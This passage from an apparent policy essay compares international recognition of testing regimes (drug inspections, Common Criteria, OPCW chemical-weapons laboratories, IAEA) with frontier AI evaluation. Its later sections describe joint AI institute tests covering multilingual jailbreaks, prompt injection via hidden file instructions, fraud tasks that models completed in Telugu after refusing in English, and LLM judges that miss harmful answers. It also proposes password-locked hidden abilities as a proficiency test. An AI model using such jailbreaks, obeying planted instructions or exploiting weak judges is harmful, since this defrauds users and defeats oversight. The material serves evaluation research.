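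The sectors required different kinds of trust. A European laboratory could test telecommunications equipment against American rules, so the American regulator only had to trust that the laboratory could follow them. An inspector in a drug factory has to judge whether the whole operation meets good manufacturing practice, including hygiene, records and quality control. To rely on that judgement, the FDA had to trust a foreign government's inspectors, their training and the system they worked in. It had to do this separately for each EU country, because each has its own inspectorate.

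Trade negotiators can sign an agreement like this, but regulators have to answer for the results. If contaminated medicine came from a factory that the FDA had never visited, most Americans would blame the FDA rather than the 1998 annex. The FDA also lacked explicit legal authority to recognise capable foreign inspectorates until Congress changed the law in 2012.

The second attempt began in May 2014, when the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) started studying how each side inspected manufacturers, according to RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals. European countries already audited one another's inspectorates, and the EU invited the FDA to observe. FDA staff first watched British and Norwegian auditors examine the Swedish inspectorate, and by March 2017 they had observed 13 more audits.

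The two sides amended the annex on 1 March 2017 in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017). The new text, the USTR's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, requires different findings from each side. The EU makes an "equivalence assessment" of the American system, while the United States makes a "capability assessment" of the European authorities. Capability was probably an easier standard for 28 different countries to meet, because an inspectorate can be capable without working the way the FDA does.

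The amended annex took effect on 1 November 2017, before the FDA had finished assessing the inspectorates. Slovakia's was the last to pass for human medicines, as GaBI Online reported in *US and EU sign milestone mutual recognition agreement*. It passed in July 2019, 21 years after the original signing. European companies could then stop repeating quality checks on medicines made in the United States. In 2023 the two sides extended the arrangement to veterinary medicines, for which the FDA has so far approved 18 of the EU's authorities, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

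I would not want to pin twenty years of delay on any single cause, but the contrast between the two attempts is suggestive.

The EU's internal audits mattered a great deal because they let an outsider judge 28 inspectorates by watching their peers examine 14 of them. AI institutes could copy this fairly cheaply. If the British and Japanese institutes audited the Canadian one, an observer from Brazil or Germany could learn how all three work. The observer wouldn't need access to an unreleased model if the audit covered procedures and old logs.

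### Accepting results and accepting decisions

None of these arrangements obliges a country to approve a product because another country has approved it. Under the OECD system, governments must accept a study "for assessment purposes" (OECD, *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*), but one government can ban a pesticide and another allow it after reading the same study. The drug regulators rely on each other's "factual findings" from factory inspections (Abdoo 2019, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*), but each still decides for itself whether a medicine works well enough to sell.

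Regulators keep some discretion even over the inspections. EMA guidance from June 2026 describes cases in which European authorities may rely on an FDA inspection and postpone one of their own while they consider an application. They decide case by case, according to the risk.

Accepting another country's decisions is much more demanding. Inside the EU's single market, a product lawfully sold in one member state can in principle be sold in the others, even if their rules differ. But member states share a parliament and a court, and they can still object on grounds such as public health. Countries without shared institutions have less reason to let a foreign regulator decide how much risk their citizens should bear.

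Suppose the British institute reports that an AI model completed 30 of 50 hacking tasks, and describes in full how it ran them. Kenya could accept the figure and still reach its own conclusion. A country whose hospitals run old, unpatched software might want the model's release delayed, while a country with better defences might not. Accepting Britain's data would save Kenya the cost of the test, but accepting a British decision that the model was safe to release would commit Kenya to British views about acceptable risk and British assumptions about whose computers are at stake.

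Data and decisions can be hard to separate. "The model completed 30 tasks" is a result, and "the model should not be released" is a decision, but evaluators also write sentences such as "the safeguards are adequate", whose truth depends on who the attackers are and how much harm is tolerable. Drug inspections have the same difficulty, since a finding that a factory follows good practice is partly a judgement. This may be one reason why countries took so long to recognise each other's inspections. An AI institute that wants others to use its reports would do well to keep the scores and logs separate from its opinion of them.

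Agreements can also cover warnings. The EU's agreements on medicines, for example, let authorities share information on quality defects, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. Herbie Bradley could imagine sharing warnings with China.

### Is anyone accredited to test frontier models?

No evaluator appears to hold accreditation for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Existing AI accreditation covers other work. In June 2026 ANAB accredited a laboratory run by the chip company NVIDIA to inspect "physical AI", such as robots and autonomous machines (ANSI, *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab*, 2026). It was ANAB's first accredited inspection programme of the kind. The laboratory serves companies that build their systems with NVIDIA's own safety platform, so it is not an independent public tester. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies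 that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, but a company could have excellent management procedures and still have a model that is very good at hacking.

The gap has become more pressing in the United States. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The underlying accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the work or what makes an auditor independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter requirements,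 but the complaint is fair. A foreign government would have even less information for judging the audits than an American customer.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered the matter earlier. It covered the whole market for AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems are trustworthy. Frontier testing is a small part of that market, in which the government counted 524 companies. Some certificates of competence were on offer, but the government could not easily tell how good they were, and no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them.

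The government compared three ways to raise quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It judged the market "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from the last two. Firms offered such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and few standards existed for accreditation. It chose to build a profession first, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills needed. BCS, the professional body for computing, now leads that effort, while NPL and the AI Security Institute work on innovation and measurement, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

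The government also found that assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need from the companies they assess. Accreditation might reassure a developer that an evaluator can keep secrets, but it doesn't give the evaluator a right to access the developer's models.

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, proposed that as a first step the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for sensitive uses, especially in critical national infrastructure. UKAS would then certify the firms that met them, giving government buyers a list of likely suppliers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would take the institute beyond its present role as a research body and would need a political decision.

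The proposal addresses the shortage of requirements by having people who test frontier models professionally write them. It is less helpful on recognition between countries, because it calls for "sovereign assurance" from domestic firms, and a country that insists on domestic evaluators for its power grid is declining to rely on foreign ones. UKAS belongs to the global arrangement, so a British accreditation could in time be accepted abroad. But other accreditors would first have to recognise the field, which can take a long time, as it did for biobanks.

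### Would accreditation freeze bad methods?

The British government also worried that certifying processes might imply a consensus "where it does not exist", because best practice in AI assurance is still emerging. It added that certification is static, which makes it harder for a firm to change its methods as better ones appear. The same concern applies to accreditation whenever the certificate names a method. A certificate like the Spanish laboratory's, valid for two years, would outlast several generations of frontier models. An evaluator might keep running an obsolete hacking test, and customers might prefer it, because it is the one named on the certificate.

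Accreditors take the opposite view. Global ACI's promotional brochure *World Accreditation Day 2026* (2026) claims that accreditation gives testing bodies a framework for safely adopting new technologies. This is only an assertion, and it comes from the organisation that runs the system. A better argument is that accreditors can grant a "flexible scope", which lets a body update its methods within set limits without a new assessment each time. European co-operation for Accreditation is already drafting guidance on flexible scopes for organisations that run proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows. Frequent retesting can also help. Desai describes a new American scheme that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

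For frontier testing, an accreditor could leave the hacking tasks off the certificate and assess whether the evaluator keeps its tuning tasks separate from its scored ones, records the computing budget, keeps full logs and looks for cheating. These practices should outlast the hacking tasks, so they seem safe to require now. An evaluator that fails on them will produce unreliable scores whatever tasks it uses.

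This flexibility makes the certificate less informative to a foreign government. It shows that the evaluator has a sound way of choosing and checking its methods, but the government still has to decide whether the current method is any good. The accreditor's assessors also have to be able to recognise a poor new method. Many of the people who could do that already work for the leading institutes, the evaluators seeking accreditation or the developers whose models they test.

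## Recognition where the testing is sensitive

A frontier evaluation may involve a company's unreleased model and a government's knowledge of how attackers work, whereas tests of car parts and pesticides rarely involve state secrets. Three international regimes, covering computer product security, chemical weapons and nuclear material, have spread testing among countries despite similar difficulties.

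### Security certificates for computer products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in bank cards. The maker writes a security target, a document that sets out which threats the product should resist and how, and then hires a laboratory licensed by a national authority. The laboratory checks the design documents, repeats some of the maker's tests, runs its own and looks for weaknesses. A national certification body supervises this work and issues the certificate.

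According to a Spanish certification report in the sec-certs archive, Panda Security sponsored the evaluation of its own product. Applus, a commercial laboratory, completed the evaluation in March 2018 and passed the product. The certification body was the National Cryptologic Centre, part of Spain's intelligence service. A foreign buyer who accepts the certificate is therefore relying on a Spanish intelligence agency's opinion of a Spanish laboratory's work.

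Each certificate has an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which describes how closely the laboratory examined the product. At EAL2, the laboratory relies mainly on a description of the design and on tests. At EAL4, it also examines source code, and the highest levels require mathematical proofs about the design. Panda's product was evaluated at EAL2, with an extra check on how the company handles flaws found later.

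Some countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement run certification bodies and issue certificates that the other members accept. The rest accept certificates but don't issue any, so they can buy evaluated products without paying for laboratories and certifiers of their own. An accepting country can become an issuer if other members examine and approve its scheme. Poland and Qatar did so in early 2023, which brought the number of issuers to 18, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

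The original arrangement, from May 2000, recognised certificates up to EAL4. Its members ratified a narrower one on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The new arrangement fully recognises certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", an agreed set of requirements for one type of product. It recognises other certificates only up to EAL2, plus the check on how makers deal with flaws. If a French laboratory evaluates a product at EAL5 without such a profile, other members need only treat the result as EAL2.

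The main reason for the change was to make laboratories' evaluations comparable. An assurance level sets how much a laboratory must examine, but the laboratory decides which attacks to try, so two laboratories could follow the rules and do quite different work. The difference matters more at higher levels, where more depends on the evaluator's skill. A profile reduces this difference by specifying the threats and tests for a type of product, such as firewalls. Makers, laboratories, governments and academics write these profiles together in the open, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*.

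Open profiles suit routine testing better than the most thorough testing. To attack a bank-card chip properly, a laboratory needs the chip's design and the latest attack methods, and neither the maker nor the certifier wants those to circulate among dozens of countries. European governments therefore kept a separate agreement, SOG-IS, under which a smaller group recognised each other's certificates at higher assurance levels. The EU has since brought this work under its own law. Elsewhere, countries largely handle high-assurance evaluation themselves.

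AI institutes could end up with a similar division. Many countries might accept each other's results from an automated set of hacking tasks with a fixed computing budget. Tests that need a model without safeguards, or the developer's internal records, would probably stay within a small group. The members of the Common Criteria arrangement recognised each other's deeper evaluations for fourteen years before they cut back, so it would be optimistic to expect AI institutes to start by recognising evaluations of that depth.

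### How a laboratory qualifies to test for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. Its inspectors may bring back soil from a bomb crater or blood from a victim, and the analysis may show that a government has committed a war crime. The OPCW has its own laboratory, but it relies on national laboratories to analyse such samples. Many of these laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries.

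Commercial-style accreditation is only the entry requirement for laboratories seeking OPCW designation. Under the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must also earn three As, or two As and a B, in three consecutive proficiency tests. After that, it must normally take a test at least once every calendar year.

The OPCW usually has one national laboratory prepare the samples and another help mark the results. The first laboratory adds several chemicals to a solid or a liquid, at 1 to 50 parts per million. It often also adds something like diesel fuel to make the chemicals harder to find, according to *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*. Each participant has to confirm a chemical's identity with at least two analytical techniques. Participants have 15 days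 from opening the samples to report their results, a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory says in Dstl's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

The test that ended in March 2026 used seven chemicals. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped with the marking. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 got an A for finding all seven, eight missed one and got a B, three got a C and two got a D, according to OPCW (2026). The marking is strict. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them.

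The marking penalises a false detection more heavily than a missed chemical. In the previous test, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that wasn't there, and it got an F (OPCW, 2025). That test was much harder for everyone, and only two of the 17 regular participants got an A. The marking makes sense because if a laboratory misses a trace of nerve agent, its partner may still find it, whereas a false detection could lead to an accusation against an innocent government.

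The OPCW can suspend a designated laboratory that does badly or withdraw its designation. Either way, the laboratory gets no more real samples until it qualifies again. Any participant that makes an error must explain the cause in writing before it can take another test.

For blood, urine and tissue, the OPCW can also check laboratories while they analyse real samples. Its *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) allows it to include control samples whose correct results it knows. A laboratory loses its designation if it gets a control wrong, whatever its grades in proficiency tests, or if it colludes with another laboratory in one of those tests.

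### One sample, two laboratories

The treaty's rules for sampling in ordinary inspections are reproduced in *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The inspected state's representatives normally take the sample, at the inspectors' request and in their presence, and the state may keep a portion or take a duplicate. Inspectors analyse the sample on the spot where possible. If they think it necessary, they can send it away, and at least two designated laboratories must then analyse it. The OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories and is responsible for keeping the samples secure. Any leftovers go back to the OPCW.

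The clearest published account of two laboratories testing samples from the same case comes from Syria. On 29 April 2013 a woman in Saraqeb died after showing symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning. United Nations investigators collected tissue from her body some weeks later, and the OPCW sent samples to one laboratory in Germany and another in the Netherlands. John, van der Schans and colleagues (2017) report in *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* that both laboratories found signs of sarin, each using procedures it had developed itself and not knowing the other was involved.

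This is stronger evidence than two laboratories using the same method would have given, because different methods are less likely to share a mistake. The two laboratories still shared a limitation. Sarin breaks down quickly in the body, so both looked for the traces it leaves behind, and John and colleagues note that some closely related nerve agents leave the same ones. That ambiguity hardly mattered here, since the treaty strictly controls all the candidates. The OPCW followed the same process after the much larger attack on Ghouta that August. It split the samples in The Hague and sent them to two laboratories, whose results agreed, according to Uzumcu (2024), who led the organisation at the time.

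The OPCW publishes every laboratory's test grades by name, but it doesn't reveal which laboratories analysed which real samples (OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains the policy). Outsiders can therefore check that the laboratories are competent, while a government that fears the result will find it harder to learn which laboratory to pressure. Current practice for AI institutes is closer to the opposite. The British institute's work on particular companies' models is often public, but no organisation publishes grades for the institutes.

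### Where the laboratories are

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries. Four of them were suspended, and judging by their grades these were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so even laboratories in well-equipped countries fail. The network has grown since July 2019, when OPCW (2019) counted 22 laboratories in 18 countries, also with four suspended. OPCW (2022) counted 25 in 21 countries, and the total reached 30 in 25 countries in August 2024, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024).

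Fourteen of the 29 laboratories are in Europe, counting Russia's two. Ten are in China, India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea. The United States has two, and Australia, Brazil and Türkiye have one each. Brazil's became the first in Latin America in 2021. The network includes countries that deeply distrust one another, which is probably one of its strengths. The OPCW can pair laboratories from different political camps, so no government has to rely on a rival's laboratory alone.

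Africa, with more than fifty countries, has no laboratory on the list. The Algerian laboratory that reported the false positive in 2025 had been the continent's first since 2006. It was on the 2024 list but was no longer on it by March 2026, apparently because it reported one wrong chemical in one test.

Others are trying to qualify. Six laboratories from five African countries took part in the test that ended in March 2026. Nigeria's and South Africa's each got a B, so each would need an A in both of the next two tests to qualify. A Moroccan gendarmerie laboratory got a C. A Moroccan police laboratory found all seven chemicals but received no grade because it was a trial participant. Laboratories in Kenya and Tanzania also took part on a trial basis; Kenya's identified three chemicals and Tanzania's identified none.

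The OPCW helps such laboratories through training and a twinning programme, in which an experienced laboratory and a less experienced one exchange staff. In 2026 it announced a two-week course in chemical analysis for African countries at South Africa's laboratory in Pretoria, and a course in Algiers on taking samples in heavily contaminated places. In January 2026 the first African fellow in a programme on biological toxins started six months of training at the OPCW's laboratory, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an invitation to apply for a similar fellowship in 2027.

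Training doesn't remove the cost. Under the biomedical rules, for example, the OPCW provides the test samples free, but the laboratory or its government pays for the analysis. A country has to keep expensive instruments and specialist staff ready every year, even though it may never receive a real sample.

The OPCW has not lowered its standard for regions without a laboratory. This keeps the grades meaningful but leaves laboratories very unevenly spread across the world. An AI network that aimed for both wide membership and reliable results would face the same choice. It could also copy the OPCW's trial places, which let newcomers practise on the same samples as everyone else without receiving a public grade.

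### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. It is a common model in proposals for an international AI agency. The IAEA does more of its laboratory work itself than the OPCW does. Its laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyse most of the uranium and plutonium samples that inspectors bring back.

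Inspectors also wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cloth. Microscopic particles on the cloth can show, for example, that a plant has enriched uranium further than its government declared. The IAEA screens these samples at Seibersdorf and sends many of them to laboratories in its Network of Analytical Laboratories, most of which belong to member states. It labels the samples with codes, so that a national laboratory doesn't know which country it is examining, and it uses control samples to check the laboratory's work. The national laboratories report their measurements to the IAEA, which combines them with its inspectors' reports and other information to judge a country's conduct.

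### What each regime keeps central

| | Common Criteria | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the sample | A laboratory the maker has hired | The OPCW, which divides it between laboratories; the inspected state may keep a portion | The IAEA, which passes some samples to national laboratories |
| Who may see the method | Anyone, for agreed profiles; a small group, for the most advanced attacks | The OPCW and the inspected state, through the inspection report | Mainly the IAEA and the laboratory, though the general techniques are public |
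| How a laboratory proves competence | A national certifier licenses and supervises it | Accreditation and regular graded tests | The IAEA approves it and checks it with control samples |
| What stays concentrated | Issuing certificates and high-assurance work | Custody of samples, choice of laboratories and compiling of results | Custody, most analysis of nuclear material, and the conclusions |

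The two weapons regimes spread the laboratory work but keep custody of the samples in one place. A central body that everyone has agreed to can hide a sample's origin, add control samples and choose the laboratories itself instead of leaving that to the inspected state. Common Criteria has no such body. The product's maker chooses and pays the laboratory, and the main safeguard is the national certifier.

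The regimes also differ on whether laboratories should use the same method. Common Criteria moved towards fixed tests because there is no single right answer to how secure a firewall is, so results are comparable only if laboratories do the same things. The OPCW's laboratories test whether a chemical is present, which does have a right answer, so two independent methods that reach it are stronger evidence than one method alone.

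Frontier evaluation involves both kinds of question. Scoring a model on fifty hacking tasks is like evaluating a firewall, and institutes need matching settings to compare their scores. But testing whether a model can carry out one particular dangerous task at all is more like looking for sarin. If one institute gets the model to do it and can show the logs, another institute's failure with different prompts doesn't refute the finding. For this kind of question, AI institutes might learn more by working separately, as the German and Dutch laboratories did, than by agreeing on a method first.

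### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In both weapons regimes the inspected party is usually a state that has accepted duties under a treaty. The owner of a frontier model is usually a company, and the British institute, for one, tests models only because developers agree to it. Treaty duties don't guarantee access either. In January 2026 OPCW inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, which they had asked the authorities to keep in place. Officials told them the cylinders were gone, and the next day said they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard in December. But Syria then had to explain this to the OPCW, which told every member state what had happened. A developer that withdrew a model from a foreign institute halfway through a test would not have to explain itself to other governments.

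Custody is a bigger difference. Once the OPCW has a vial of soil, it can divide the soil, store some and test it again years later, even if the inspected state or the maker of the chemical objects. Institutes usually test a closed model through a connection to the developer's computers, so instead of each holding a sample, they share a service that the developer can change or switch off.

Splitting a chemical sample among several laboratories makes the result more trustworthy at little extra risk, because contaminated soil has little commercial value. A developer could in principle give copies of a closed model to several institutes too, but it would have much more to lose than a state that hands over soil. The model's parameters are the entire product, and each extra institute that held a copy would be another place to steal them from.

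Common Criteria is closer to AI evaluation in this respect, because makers take part voluntarily. They do so largely because some governments won't buy certain products without a certificate. Few governments have set a similar condition for frontier models, though many are potential customers.

The proficiency tests would be much easier to copy than the custody rules because they don't need a developer's consent. An organiser could take an open-weight model, train it to hide some harmless ability unless the prompt contains a password, and send identical copies to thirty institutes. Each would have 15 days to identify the hidden ability. The organiser would know the right answer, which AI evaluators usually don't, and could fail any institute that reported an ability the model didn't have. A good grade would show that an institute can find planted abilities, but it might still miss ones that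 arose in ordinary training. Even so, the grades would help Kenya decide, on better evidence than it has now, whether to rely on a report from Britain or Japan.

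## What the joint tests by AI institutes found

Nobody grades AI institutes, but several of them have tested the same models together. The Network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of safeguards in ten languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. Papers published in January 2026 describe the same experiments as the last two exercises. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to the original reports, which came out in June and July 2025.

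There does not seem to have been a fourth exercise. In its account of the Network's July 2026 meeting, the AI Security Institute mentions more guidance to come, especially on agents, but no new joint test.

The institutes ran all three exercises mainly to improve their methods and cautioned against reading much into the models' scores, so the results are better evidence about the testers than about the models.

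### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with a standard way of scoring. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The institutes knew the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they mainly wanted to learn how to run a test jointly.

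On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but their first scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text and to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

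For SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The score, F1, combines the share of the correct answer that the model gives with the share of the model's answer that is correct.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1, %) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
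| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was more than nine points higher than the British team's. Neither team made a mistake, but a government that saw only the British score would rate the model's reading ability noticeably lower than a government that saw only the American score would.

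The Network called the corrected maths scores "aligned", but they might not meet the usual standard for agreement in metrology. That depends on what the Network's ± figures mean, which it doesn't define. If they are standard errors, the E_n ratio between the British and American maths scores is 1.02, just outside the usual limit of 1. If they are already 95% ranges, the ratio is about 2. For reading comprehension, the ratio is at least 9. Singapore's scores came without an uncertainty, so they would not have counted in a key comparison.

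A gap of 1.6 points in school maths is too small for any government to act on, but it remained after three expert teams had met weekly and debugged their code together, even though each answer on the test was either right or wrong.

The AI institutes fixed the larger gap by looking for their errors while they could see everyone's results, unlike institutes in a key comparison. This is a better way to find bugs, but it makes their final agreement weak evidence that each would have got the right score alone. The Network discussed having teams register their methods before the next test.

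The American institute's run of MMMLU led more directly to the next exercise. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written its worked examples only in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Nine members took part in the second exercise, which *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. Singapore led it, though *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also credits Japan and the UK as leaders.

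The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), with 699 prompts. Most concerned violent crime, other crimes, invasions of privacy or breaches of intellectual property. The other 251 were attempts at jailbreaking, meant to trick the model into breaking its instructions, for example by revealing a password. Members produced over 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although they translated only part of the set into some languages.

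Singapore ran the prompts in every language. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes judged the answers in the languages they knew. When the model and the people disagreed, the human verdict counted.

By that measure, more than 80% of one model's answers and more than 60% of the other's were acceptable in every language, with averages of 85.1% and 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest on intellectual property. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, and one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best language.

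French and English scores were only about one point apart overall, but both models did 8 to 10 points better in English at resisting jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better in French at protecting private information. The Korean team looked at 127 jailbreak attempts where the model had answered differently in Korean and English. In 98 of them the attack worked only in Korean, so a developer that tested only in English would have missed them. In the other 29 it worked only in English.

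In a side experiment, Japan reran the Japanese prompts and Australia the Mandarin ones to find out whether the computing environment changed the results. They used the same settings as Singapore in slightly different environments. This experiment would most interest anyone hoping to rely on another country's tests, but Vij and colleagues never report how closely the repeats agreed with Singapore's runs. They describe Singapore's own trial runs, three in English and two in Japanese, as "sufficiently consistent", but give no figure and don't define "sufficiently".

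In Japan's chapter, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. These figures can't settle whether Japan's results match Singapore's, because they appear to rest on automated marking, whereas Singapore's main figures rest on human marking. The chapter also doesn't match its models 1 and 2 to the models A and B used elsewhere. A small table of Singapore's, Japan's and Australia's scores would have been the best evidence so far on whether one institute can reproduce another's safety test.

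### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The Network published its third exercise to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The same nine members took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking.

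For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes wrote or adapted 156 tasks and translated them from English into eight languages. These included Hindi for the first time but no longer included Cantonese or Malay. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of task in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In some, the user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request is harmless, but a file that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest are harmless but easy to handle badly. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file when one of the tweets contains a password.

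The tools were simulations, so no agent could really send money or publish a password. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. In one, the agent has to pose as customer service at Safaricom, a phone company, and send someone a fake link for resetting a mobile-money PIN. Both models refused this task in English but carried it out in Telugu.

Singapore ran the main tests once for each model and language. The larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller, open-weight model passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. In the previous exercise, some categories had reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the drop is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model that refuses to describe a crime may still help commit one when it has the tools.

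Most differences between languages are hard to interpret because, with 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Overall, only the larger model did better in English than in the other languages.

The pass rate also mixes safety with ability. A model that can't do a harmless task fails it, and agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Poor language skills can also make a model look safe to a regulator who sees only the pass rate. The Canadian team found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user was harmless, even if a file contained a hidden instruction. The team suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, since they also failed more often to use their tools. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

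South Korea and France tried some variations. South Korea ran the larger model at eleven temperature settings, which control how random a model's choices are, and repeated each run five times. It found no significant difference in how safely the model behaved. It also found that larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller ones, with one unexplained exception.

### When a model marks the answers

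Automated judges would make it much cheaper to spread testing across countries, because a small institute could mark thousands of answers without hiring speakers of every language. The second and third exercises both checked the automated judgments against human ones.

In the second exercise, the judge and the human markers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages they disagreed on no more than 5%. Often the model had begun with a warning but then given harmful advice, and the judge had accepted the warning. The Canadian team also noticed possible bias when the judge accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who used illegal ammunition to defend his town, but rejected a Farsi version with an Afghan name.

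Low disagreement between the judge and humans can hide a serious weakness. Japan published a full breakdown for 800 answers to the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property. The judge and the humans agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 741 cases, or 93%, mainly because most answers were fine. The judge never rejected an answer that humans accepted, but it missed more than half of the answers that humans found unacceptable (59 of 111).

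Judging agents proved harder. The third exercise used two judges, a large closed model called C and a smaller open one called D. On average they disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Several teams gave separate figures for fraud and for leaks:

| Language | Fraud: judge C (%) | Fraud: judge D (%) | Leaks: judge C (%) | Leaks: judge D (%) |
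|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 16 | 20 | 34 |
| French | 10 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Korean | 9 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| Hindi | 27 | 44 | 25 | 52 |
| Kiswahili | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Mandarin | 34 | 45 | 52 | 65 |

The judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, they classed the task as harmless when an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than people. France criticized the design because the prompt made the judge identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. France wrote a shorter prompt without that step and tried it on another model.

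The table also shows how easily institutes can calculate the same statistic differently. Seah and colleagues give a range of 15% to 36% for judge C across all languages and name Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili as the worst, but the Australian team's figures for Mandarin are above that range. The main analysis left out answers that people couldn't classify, while the Australian team seems to have counted them as disagreements.

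Human marking was not fully reliable either. In the second exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their own verdicts on a second look. Several languages had only one annotator. The annotators could also see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced them. The next time, Singapore kept the judge's verdicts on a separate sheet.

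The third exercise allows a rough comparison between human markers, because Singapore ran the English tasks only once and every team was describing the same answers. Canada reports a 57.1% pass rate for the larger model in English, and France reports 60%. For the smaller model on harmless tasks, Japan reports 28% and Australia 12%. There were only 25 such tasks, so Japan apparently counted seven passes and Australia three. They may have treated technical failures differently. A foreign government that read only one of these two chapters would not have known that the institutes' pass rates for the same answers differed by more than a factor of two.

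Some disagreements have no right answer. One prompt in the second exercise treated *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. The Cantonese annotators, who were working in Canada, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016. An answer that reproduced the poem could be a failure in one country and acceptable in another.

### Hacking tests with the settings changed

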